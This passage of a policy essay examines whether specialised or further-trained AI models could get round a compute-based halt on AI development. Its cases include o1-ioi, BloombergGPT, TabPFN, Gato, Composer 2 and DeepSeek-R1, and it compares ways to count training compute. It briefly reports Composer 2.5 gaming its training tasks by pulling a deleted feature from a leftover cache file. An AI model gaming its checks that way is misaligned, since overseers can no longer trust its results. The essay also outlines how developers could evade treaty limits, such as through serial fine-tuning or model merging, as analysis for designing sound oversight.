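4. It ranked the groups by a learned estimate of quality, with penalties for failed tests and for earlier submissions from the same group.
5. It submitted the best program from the top group, taking the subtasks in turn and starting with the hardest.

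In the live 2024 contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points, near the middle of the field. Submitting fifty randomly chosen programs per problem would have averaged 156 points, so the strategy for choosing submissions added 57. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The model had written programs good enough for gold, but the strategy could not reliably select them.

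The later general model, o3, did not need the strategy. OpenAI gave it each problem whole, sampled 1,024 answers and submitted the 50 on which it had used the most computation. It scored 395.64 within the normal submission limit. During training, o3 had learned to do some of the checking itself, often by writing a slow, simple program and comparing its outputs with those of a faster one.

OpenAI also estimated how the systems would rank on Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests:

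| System | Rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1 with further training on programming | 1807 |
| The same model, rejecting programs that failed the public tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi with the full strategy | 2214 |
| o3 | 2724 |

Codeforces ratings work much like chess ratings. A competitor with a lead of d points has an expected chance of winning of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

By this formula, o3 would beat o1-ioi about 95% of the time, and o1-ioi would beat the original o1 about 96% of the time. The gain from specialising o1 was therefore slightly larger than the gain from o1-ioi to o3. Three-quarters of the gain from specialising came from choosing among programs, which did not change the model's weights.

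The comparison shows that a much stronger general model can beat a specialist built on a weaker one. OpenAI trained o3 with far more compute than o1, so the results do not show that general training is the better use of a given amount of compute. OpenAI also tested o3 on the Olympiad problems after the contest, though it checked that they were not in the training data. A similar change took place in mathematics, where general models reached Olympiad gold in 2025, a year after AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 reached silver.

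### BloombergGPT and GPT-4

Bloomberg, the financial data company, trained a language model on a mixture of financial and general text. *BloombergGPT* (2023) reports that the model has 50.6 billion parameters and was trained on 569 billion tokens. OpenAI released GPT-4 in the same month that paper was published. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's scores with those published for BloombergGPT and with those of much smaller models trained for single tasks.

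| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the tone of financial news | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Judging the tone of news and posts towards a specific subject | 75 | 88 | 87 |
| Classifying headlines about commodities | 82 | 86 | 95 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 61 | 57 | 83 |
| Answering linked questions about financial reports | 43 | 76 | 61 |

The scores are out of 100. The last row gives the share of correct answers, and the others use a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms.

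BloombergGPT had beaten three general models of its own generation on four of these five tasks, even though one of those models, BLOOM, had 176 billion parameters. Financial training seems to have helped, but GPT-4 then beat BloombergGPT on four of the five. Li and colleagues suggest GPT-4's greater size may explain this. GPT-4's lead was large on the questions about financial reports, which require calculation and multi-step reasoning, skills a model can learn from many kinds of text.

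The small specialists clearly beat GPT-4 at the headline and name-finding tasks, but they were very narrow. The one that scored 83 for finding names had trained on financial agreements similar to those in the test, while the same type of model scored 17 when trained on a general collection of text. GPT-4 is also far behind the general models of 2026, so the specialists may since have lost their lead.

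Despite its name, BloombergGPT might not benefit from an exemption for specialised models. Its training took about

6 × (5.06 × 10^10) × (5.69 × 10^11) ≈ 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP

BloombergGPT also generates language, so it meets the European criterion for a general-purpose model. It would have needed approval under the MIRI draft treaty. *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) notes that its financial training did not reduce its general abilities, so it was in effect a general language model trained on an unusual amount of financial text.

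### Tables, where specialists still lead

Hospitals, banks and factories keep much of their data in tables, with a row for each patient, loan or machine. A common task is to predict a missing entry, such as whether a borrower will default, from the other columns. The standard tool has long been gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it.

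TabPFN, a family of models from the company Prior Labs, now competes with them. It is a transformer that learns only from synthetic tables. Software invents cause-and-effect rules, generates a table from them and hides some of the answers for the model to predict. In use, the model receives a real table with some answers missing and fills them in without any change to its weights. In simplified form, the final step of the latest version calculates the probability of an answer as

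p = Σ αₙ × yₙ

where yₙ is 1 if row n has that answer and 0 if it does not, and αₙ is a weight that is larger for rows that resemble the new one. The weights add up to 1. Suppose three past patients receive weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first and third were ill. The model gives the new patient a 70% chance of being ill.

Prior Labs reports in *TabPFN-3* (2026) that its own model beats every other model on a standard benchmark, including carefully tuned combinations of models. It has 53 million parameters for predicting categories and 58 million for predicting numbers. It can handle a million rows, up from about 1,000 for the first TabPFN.

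Language models do best on tables when there are very few labelled examples. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026), a review of specialised models, finds that this advantage is narrow, and that boosted trees cost much less and overtake language models as the number of examples grows. *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026) also considers general language models unsuited to predicting from table rows given in a prompt. A general model that can write and run code could still train the boosted trees itself, so the specialists' lead is in making the prediction directly.

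The results differ from those in finance and programming partly because the answer often depends on numerical patterns peculiar to one table. A model trained on every medical textbook would still have to work out how 12 measurements interact in one hospital's patients. Training on text gives it little practice at this, while TabPFN's developers can generate as many practice tables as they like. Financial questions and programming problems are written in words and code, so general reading and reasoning skills help directly.

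Protein structure prediction has more in common with tables. The model has to place thousands of atoms precisely, using patterns in amino-acid sequences that written descriptions barely capture, so specialists probably keep an advantage over language models there too. But breadth can still help within such a field. The largest ESM3, for example, outperformed ESMFold at predicting structures.

A halt based on compute would barely affect models like TabPFN. A model with 53 million parameters would need about 31 trillion training tokens to reach the draft treaty's reporting threshold by the rule of thumb, though the rule is only a rough guide for a network that processes tables.

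### Gato: one network for 604 tasks

If training on one narrow task improved performance on others enough, developers might build a general system by combining many such tasks. DeepMind tried this with Gato, described in *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022). A single transformer with 1.18 billion parameters played Atari games, stacked blocks with a robot arm, captioned pictures and held simple conversations. DeepMind converted words, images, button presses and joint movements into one sequence of tokens or similar units, and trained the model to predict the words and actions.

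About 85% of each Gato training batch was control data, mostly recordings of specialist agents trained by reinforcement learning. Gato reached at least half of the specialist's score on more than 450 of the 604 tasks. That is a wide range for a single set of weights, but it does not show that learning one task helped with the others.

Reed and colleagues left four tasks out of training, then fine-tuned smaller versions of Gato on demonstrations of each. They compared a version with no pre-training to versions pre-trained on all the data, on data from the task's domain, or on text and images alone.

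| New task | Which pre-training helped |
|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a moving cart | All the data helped most, then the same domain; text and images did not help |
| Assembling an object with a simulated robot | All the data helped most, then the same domain; text and images made results worse |
| Collecting apples in a 3D maze | The same domain was enough; text and images also helped |
| Atari boxing | None; the untrained network seemed to do best |

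The researchers suspect that the boxing game looked too different from everything else in the training data. Text and images may have helped in the maze because its scenes look more natural.

Pre-training helped much more with a new block-stacking task on a real robot. After 500 demonstrations, Gato succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a model trained only on those demonstrations. But Gato had already been trained to stack other combinations of blocks with the same type of arm, so this was transfer between closely related tasks.

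Sharing one network also weakened Gato's performance on Atari games. When the developers trained a network of the same size on Atari alone, it beat the average human score in 44 games, while Gato did so in 23. They thought a larger Gato might close the gap, and its scores rose with size, but they had kept it small enough to control a robot in real time. A review of the field, *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), also concluded that Gato did not fully benefit from sharing one framework. DeepMind later applied the same training procedure to robot arms in *RoboCat* (2023), an agent that generated some of its own training data for new tasks.

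Gato would be easy to miss under a halt that relied on compute. Its training run covered a million batches of 512 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long:

6 × (1.18 × 10^9) × (5.24 × 10^11) ≈ 3.7 × 10^21 FLOP

That is about a third of the draft treaty's reporting threshold. A test of data breadth would have identified Gato as general immediately, although it was mediocre at many of its tasks. How Gato learned matters more for a halt, because specialist agents supplied most of its data. Developers could keep improving such agents during a halt and later train a single general agent on recordings of them.

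### Learning from patterns before words

Another group of experiments tests whether a network can acquire general skills from data that has no meaning. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, used cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each on or off. A fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible combinations of states, so there are 2^8, or 256, possible rules. Some rules soon produce a uniform row or a repeating pattern, some produce apparent disorder, and a few produce intricate structures.

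The researchers trained small GPT-2 models on a range of rules, one model per rule. They then froze each model's main layers and trained only new input and output layers to solve puzzles with coloured shapes and to predict chess moves. Models that had learned more complex rules generally picked up the puzzles faster and predicted chess moves better. Some of the most chaotic rules gave worse results, probably because they contained too little structure to learn.

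The title overstates the result. Training on automata gave the models useful ways to process sequences, but it did not teach them chess, and they still needed training on each task. Most eventually solved the puzzles almost perfectly, whichever automaton rule they had started with.

Later researchers used such data as a short warm-up before ordinary language training. Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, trained a one-billion-parameter model on strings of matching brackets before training it on text. The model needed 33% fewer tokens in total to reach the same prediction error as a model trained without the warm-up. Random strings made results worse, so the structure of the bracket data evidently mattered. Too much training on brackets also made results worse.

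In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) first trained models on a few million tokens of simple list operations, such as sorting or removing duplicates. The models then reached the usual error with 55% of the web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics normally needed. The benefits persisted in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters.

*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these tests. A small, randomly generated neural network sets the rule for each automaton, so the model must infer a new rule from every sequence. After a warm-up on 164 million automaton tokens, a model with three billion parameters reached the usual error 1.6 times as fast. If the same warm-up cut the compute needed for leading models by a factor of 1.6, it would equal about five months of algorithmic progress, assuming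 a threefold improvement per year. The gains in reasoning were less consistent. A smaller model's score on school mathematics, with 32 attempts per problem, rose only from 36.6% to 37.9%, while its score on a mixed set of reasoning tasks, with four attempts, rose from 25.9% to 36.5%.

Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues got less encouraging results in *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (September 2026). They tried artificial grammars, automata, piano music and protein sequences as warm-ups before training small models on English, Dutch and Chinese. Music and grammars clearly reduced the models' prediction error, and proteins reduced it slightly, but no warm-up reliably improved scores on tests of grammar, reading and knowledge. Extra English text helped much more. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, found that automata made a better warm-up than ordinary text. The two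 studies used very different amounts of language data, and extra text probably helps a model more when it has little to learn from.

In all the language experiments, the models still needed ordinary training afterwards. After its warm-up on automata, the three-billion-parameter model trained on 98 billion tokens of text, about 600 times as many as in the warm-up. An automaton contains no vocabulary or facts, so a model cannot learn from it what a contract or a virus is. Lee and colleagues hope eventually to do all pre-training on synthetic data and then teach meaning with a small, curated set of texts, but they describe this as an open problem.

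These experiments are therefore much better evidence for method transfer than for growth into generality. They might also be hard to contain under a halt. By the rule of thumb, even the three-billion-parameter run needed only about 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP, so the draft treaty would not have required anyone to report it. Inspectors testing for data breadth could miss the warm-up entirely if they examined it as a separate project, because they would find only patterns of coloured cells.

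### If only the specialists kept improving

Reed and colleagues write that general models that make better use of computation have historically tended to overtake specialised ones, "eventually". Both o3 and GPT-4 fit that pattern, but each came from a new and larger training effort. If OpenAI had stopped general training at o1, o1-ioi would have kept its 541-point lead over o1, and the company could have continued to improve o1-ioi's strategy.

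In later work, *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) applied a similar process of sampling, grouping and ranking to gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. With this process, the model reached the gold-medal standard on the 2025 informatics Olympiad. A halt on training would not prevent this kind of improvement, which needs only an existing model and enough chips to run it many times.

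The historical record may also understate what specialised models can do, because developers have little reason to keep working on one after a general model overtakes it. During a halt, researchers and chips would probably move from general models to specialised ones, and those projects would have years to mature.

How far specialised models could advance would depend on the field. TabPFN's developers can generate new tables indefinitely, and a computer can check a program or a formal proof. A new BloombergGPT would have a limited supply of financial text and could not gain better reasoning from a new general model. A specialist built on an existing model might also reach that model's limits, though nobody knows how close today's specialists are to them.

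A specialised model does not become general by leading its field, even for ten years. Better predictions from tables of hospital data would be a reason to allow specialised work, and would pose little of the danger that a halt is meant to prevent. Programming is a harder case, because better programs can speed up AI research and a specialist like o1-ioi is itself a general-purpose model with extra training.

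## Further training of existing general-purpose weights for one domain

OpenAI made o1-ioi from a model it owned. A company without its own model can download one and train it further on a single subject, which is cheap because someone else has already paid for the pre-training. During a halt, regulators would have to decide how much further training to allow, and find out whether training a model in one subject improves it only in that subject.

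### Composer 2, a coding model built on Kimi

Cursor, an American company, makes a program for writing software with AI. In March 2026 it released Composer 2, a coding model, without mentioning that the model was based on Kimi K2.5, a general-purpose model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released. This came to light after Moonshot employees examined Composer 2, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). Moonshot then confirmed it in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2026), that called Cursor's use of Kimi K2.5 an authorised commercial partnership.

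Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company trained Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Cursor continued pre-training Kimi K2.5 on data that was mostly code, then briefly fine-tuned it on coding tasks. It then trained the model with reinforcement learning, using a variant of GRPO. The model made several attempts at each software task in a close copy of Cursor's own program, where it could edit files, run commands and search the web.

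The first of the two main stages, continued pre-training, improved the results of the second, reinforcement learning. Cursor ran a trial with a smaller model from Alibaba's Qwen series, varying the amount of continued pre-training and then applying identical reinforcement learning to each version. The versions that had become better at predicting code earned higher rewards. A rule that limited each stage separately would not account for this combined effect.

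| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | 61.3 | 58.2 | 63.9 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 61.7 | 58.0 | 66.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.7 | 75.8 | 76.8 |

Composer 2 came close to two leading general-purpose models at programming. The size of its improvement over Kimi is less certain, because Cursor produced nearly all these figures itself. Moonshot reports a score of 73.0 for Kimi on SWE-bench Multilingual, which would reduce Composer 2's gain on that benchmark from 8.6 points to 0.7. The largest gain was on CursorBench, which Cursor assembled from its own engineers' work and which closely resembles the training tasks.

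### How much of Composer 2 is Cursor's work

Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that only about a quarter of the compute spent on the final model came from the base, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). The Decoder reported that he said a quarter of the pre-training, which would be a different claim. Cursor built Composer 2.5 from the same Kimi weights and released it in May 2026. The company put its own share for that model at 85%, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*.

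Cursor's technical report gives no total in FLOP, but the rule of thumb allows a rough estimate. Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on about 30 trillion tokens, counting those used for the earlier K2 model on which it is based:

6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) ≈ 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP

If that was a quarter of the total, Cursor added about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. Robinson had a reason to stress Cursor's contribution, because he was answering critics who thought the company had passed off someone else's model as its own. He also did not explain what he was counting. But even if Cursor added only a tenth of this estimate, it would have used 17 times the 10^23 FLOP that the MIRI draft treaty allows for post-training.

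It is also unclear how specialised Composer 2 is. Aman Sanger, a Cursor co-founder, said it "won't help you do your taxes" and "won't be able to write poems". But Cursor's published scores cover only programming, and Kimi K2.5 could do both. Even if Composer 2 has lost these abilities, they might be as easy to restore as Goedel-Prover-V2's use of software tools.

Composer 2.5 is a better guide to what developers could do during a halt, because some of its training methods need no stronger model to learn from. Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before, according to its *Introducing Composer 2.5*. In some of them, an agent removes a feature from a working program, the model has to rebuild it, and the program's existing tests check the result. Cursor also used the model as its own teacher. When the model made a mistake, such as calling a tool that did not exist, software inserted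 a hint at that point, and Cursor trained the model to respond without the hint more as it did with the hint.

These tasks were easier to exploit than Lean proofs. In one case, the model recovered part of a deleted feature from a leftover cache file instead of working it out. Cursor says it found such cases with monitoring tools.

By June, Cursor was training a model from scratch with at least ten times as much compute. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model* reports that the company meant it to work beyond coding. Cursor could also use the engineers, software and training methods behind Composer for that project. An exemption for coding models could therefore help a company prepare to build a general-purpose one.

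### Whether skill spreads from one subject to others

We can't tell from Cursor's results whether training on code improved Kimi at anything else. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled experiment on the same question for mathematics. The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a general language model, on mathematics problems. One copy learned by supervised fine-tuning, imitating correct solutions written by a larger Qwen model. Another learned by reinforcement learning with GRPO and was rewarded only for correct final answers.

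| Test | Base model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (recognising invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

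Imitation and reinforcement learning both improved performance in mathematics and science, but imitation damaged several other abilities, which reinforcement learning preserved or improved. Huan and colleagues saw a similar difference among more than 20 published models, though those models also differed in size and training data.

Reinforcement learning changed the model's predictions of the next token much less than imitation did. A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning trains the model on answers it wrote itself, whereas imitation pushes it towards another model's way of writing. Measurements of the model's internal representations fit this explanation less well. On tasks that need little reasoning, the representations shifted by 38.2 with imitation and 36.9 with reinforcement learning, although the scores were very different.

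The amount of transfer also depends on how one measures it. Huan and colleagues use an index:

transfer = 100 × (average relative gain on other tasks) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

The reinforcement learning model's reported index for other reasoning tasks is 79.6. Most of this comes from a planning test on which the base model scored only 10.7, so the rise to 65.4 after reinforcement learning counts as a relative gain of 511%. Recalculating from the published scores gives an index of about 84 with the planning test and 15 without it. Imitation training produced a similar jump, so the base model may have been bad at giving answers in the expected form. The rise in the programming score, from 29.7 to 40.6, is probably better evidence that a skill carried over to another domain.

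Training on games can also improve a model's mathematics. *SPIRAL* (2025) had Qwen3-4B-Base play games against itself. Training only on Kuhn poker, a three-card game, improved its results by 8.6% on mathematics tests and 8.4% on general reasoning. The developers think the model learned to work through cases and calculate expected values. *Play to Generalize* (2025) presents ViGaL, a version of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained on the arcade game Snake and a puzzle about rotated objects. Its average score on visual mathematics problems rose by about three points, although the reinforcement learning included no mathematics problems.

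*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) compared reinforcement learning across six domains. Models improved at mathematics, programming and science even when trained on other domains, but improved little at logic puzzles, simulation and tables without direct training on them. The paper suggests this is because the models had already seen a great deal of mathematics, code and science in pre-training.

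All four studies used Qwen models, which may respond unusually well to this kind of training. *Spurious Rewards* (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B rewards at random, and its score on MATH500 still rose by 21 points, compared with 29 when the rewards were correct. Models from other families gained much less from random rewards, or nothing. Part of the improvement from games could therefore come from behaviours that almost any reinforcement learning brings out in Qwen. Repeating the experiments with random rewards and other base models would show how much the games contributed.

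### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability or draws it out

Yang Yue and colleagues made a broader objection in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They argued that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already find. Their evidence comes from giving models many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

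1 − (1 − p)^k

Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning when given few attempts at each problem, but the base models caught up and often overtook them when both had many. Shao and colleagues had noticed something similar with DeepSeekMath. To see how this can happen, suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves one of them 60% of the time and the other never, so its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 2% to 30%. With 256 attempts, the base model has a 99.4% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model can still solve only one.

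If the objection is right, the weights that exist when a halt begins limit what reinforcement learning can achieve. Yue and colleagues found that imitating a stronger model could extend a model's range, but during a halt the best models would have no stronger model to imitate.

One reply is that a model given many attempts can reach the right answer by luck. Every answer in the AIME competition is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of being right at least once. Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' solutions to the hardest problems and found valid reasoning for most of the problems they checked. But in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer were correct. By that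 measure, the trained model kept its lead even with many attempts.

Training may also have been too short in the earlier experiments. In *ProRL* (2025), Nvidia researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture of tasks. It learned to solve some logic puzzles that the starting model had failed on every attempt. A small model has more left to learn, so the strongest models might not gain as much.

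Cursor reports that Composer 2, a much larger model, improved both its average score and the score of its best attempt during reinforcement learning. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush concludes that the model was finding new solutions as well as favouring those it could already find. This is a developer's account of its own model, and it covers long software tasks, for which hundreds of attempts are expensive. Yue and colleagues often needed that many before the base models caught up.

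During a halt, drawing out a model's existing abilities could matter almost as much as adding new ones. An agent repairing a computer network may get only one attempt, and nobody may be able to pick out a good plan among 256 generated by the model. If further training raises the agent's success rate from 2% to 60%, it becomes much more useful and potentially more dangerous, even if the base model could in principle have done the same thing.

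### The compute behind DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning

The ability to reason at length, which DeepSeek drew out of its base model or added to it, cost little compared with pre-training. Guo and colleagues report the time used on H800 chips, a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market with the same peak speed. The conversion works as it did for AlphaProof:

FLOP = chip-hours × 3,600 × (9.89 × 10^14) × u

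where u is again the fraction of peak speed. Reinforcement learning usually falls short of the 40% common in pre-training, because chips spend much of their time fetching data from memory while the model writes its answers.

| Stage | Chip-hours | FLOP at 20% of peak | At 40% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | 7.2 × 10^22 | 1.4 × 10^23 | 3.6 × 10^23 |
| Creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | 3.6 × 10^21 | 7.1 × 10^21 | 1.8 × 10^22 |
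| R1 | 41,000 | 2.9 × 10^22 | 5.8 × 10^22 | 1.5 × 10^23 |
| Total | 147,000 | 1.0 × 10^23 | 2.1 × 10^23 | 5.2 × 10^23 |

If the chips ran at 40% of peak speed, R1-Zero's training would exceed the draft treaty's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP but R1's would not, and at 20% neither would. Before DeepSeek published the chip-hours, Epoch AI had estimated that R1's reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. That is more than the chips could have done in those hours at full speed, so the estimate was probably too high, unless the chips did much of the work in a less precise number format that doubles their peak speed.

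Counting operations directly gives a much lower figure. If R1-Zero's answers averaged 8,000 tokens, it generated about 4.3 × 10^10 tokens over its 10,400 steps of 512 answers. The sum is the same as for DeepSeekMath, except that R1-Zero needed no reward model, so each token takes about ten operations per active parameter instead of 12:

10 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (4.3 × 10^10) ≈ 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP

This estimate assumes an average length and leaves out the extra computation for attention over long answers, but it suggests that the chips may have spent most of their time waiting. By this estimate, R1-Zero would have needed approval under the draft treaty but was far below the limit. A developer who ran the chips more efficiently could have done several times as much training in the same number of hours.

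If inspectors count operations, MIRI's treaty may still allow enough post-training to turn an existing general language model into a reasoning model like R1. The limit is therefore fairly generous for a treaty meant to keep new models below the frontier.

### Three ways to count further training

The draft treaty sets the same limit for every model, whereas the threshold in European rules depends on the original model's training compute. According to the European Commission, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of that compute. They then have to document only the changes and the new training data. California's SB 53 counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning towards its threshold of 10^26 operations.

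A halt could count training compute by either the European or the Californian method, though neither rule prohibits any training. Suppose a developer starts from a model trained with 3 × 10^24 FLOP, about as much as DeepSeek-V3, and trains it further on ten subjects in turn, from mathematics to law, using 8 × 10^22 FLOP for each.

| Method of counting | One run | All ten runs | Composer 2, by the estimate above |
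|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft: 10^23 FLOP of post-training | Within the limit, with approval | Eight times the limit if added together | About 170 times the limit |
| EU: a third of the original compute | 2.7% of the original | 27%, below the threshold | 300%, above the threshold |
| SB 53: 10^26 FLOP in total | 3.1 × 10^24, below | 3.8 × 10^24, below | 2.3 × 10^25, below |

Only the draft treaty's limit would stop the series, and only if inspectors added up the runs. The second run would then take the total over the limit. The developer could complete all ten runs under the European method, and more than 1,200 under SB 53's method before reaching the threshold.

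A relative limit also gives the most capable models the most room. A model pre-trained with 10^26 FLOP could receive another 3.3 × 10^25, more than 300 times the draft treaty's allowance. And if regulators treated each modified model as a new original, the allowance would grow every time. After n modifications at the limit, total compute would have risen by a factor of

(4/3)^n

Eight modifications would multiply it tenfold without any of them crossing the threshold. If a halt used this method, modifications would always have to be measured against the weights that existed when the halt began.

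SB 53's method doesn't have this gap, because it always counts from the original training run. But a limit on the total high enough to allow any further training of the largest existing models would allow a great deal of further training for smaller ones. A fixed allowance for all training since the halt began, the rule that suited DeepSeekMath, would avoid this problem.

Even that would not deal with specialists trained side by side. The developer could make ten copies of the original model, train each on one subject, and then combine them by a method called model merging:

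merged weights = original weights + λ × Σ (specialist's weights − original weights)

where λ controls how strongly the changes count. For ten specialists with 671 billion parameters each, this takes on the order of 10^13 operations, which an H100 could do in a small fraction of a second if moving the data took no time. Merged models often lose some of each specialist's skill, so merging is not a perfect substitute for training one model on everything. But each copy would have stayed within the draft treaty's limit, and the merging itself would use almost none of the allowance. Inspectors would need to charge a merged model for the training of all the specialists that went into it.

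DeepSeek started R1 from the base model's weights, not from R1-Zero's, but used some of R1-Zero's answers to prepare R1's first training examples. If regulators counted only the chip-hours used to change R1's own weights, they would leave out the 101,000 used to train R1-Zero, although R1 benefited from that training.

### Testing general ability before and after

None of these methods can distinguish training that improves one skill from training that improves many. Regulators could instead test a model on subjects unrelated to the new data, both before and after the training, and bar the developer from releasing it or training it further if its scores rose too much. Such tests would have distinguished the two mathematics models in the experiment by Huan and colleagues, because one improved at programming and the other got worse.

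MIRI's main objection to capability limits is that nobody knows what a new model can do until after training. The objection is weaker when developers further train an existing model, because inspectors would already know the original model's abilities and could test copies at intervals during a run and stop it early. They would still have to check for hidden abilities, as with Goedel-Prover-V2, and keep the test questions secret so that developers could not train on them.

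Small gains would be hard to detect. If a model answers half of N questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(0.25 / N)

With 200 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about five. A real gain of one point would be too small to distinguish from chance variation. With 5,000 questions, the standard error of the difference falls to one point, and using the same questions both times would usually reduce it further.

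The developer with ten subjects could therefore pass every test if each run raised the model's general ability by only one point and inspectors compared each version only with the one before. By the end, the model would be ten points better than the original. Inspectors would catch this if they compared every version with the model from the start of the halt, which would mean keeping a copy of those weights until the halt ended.
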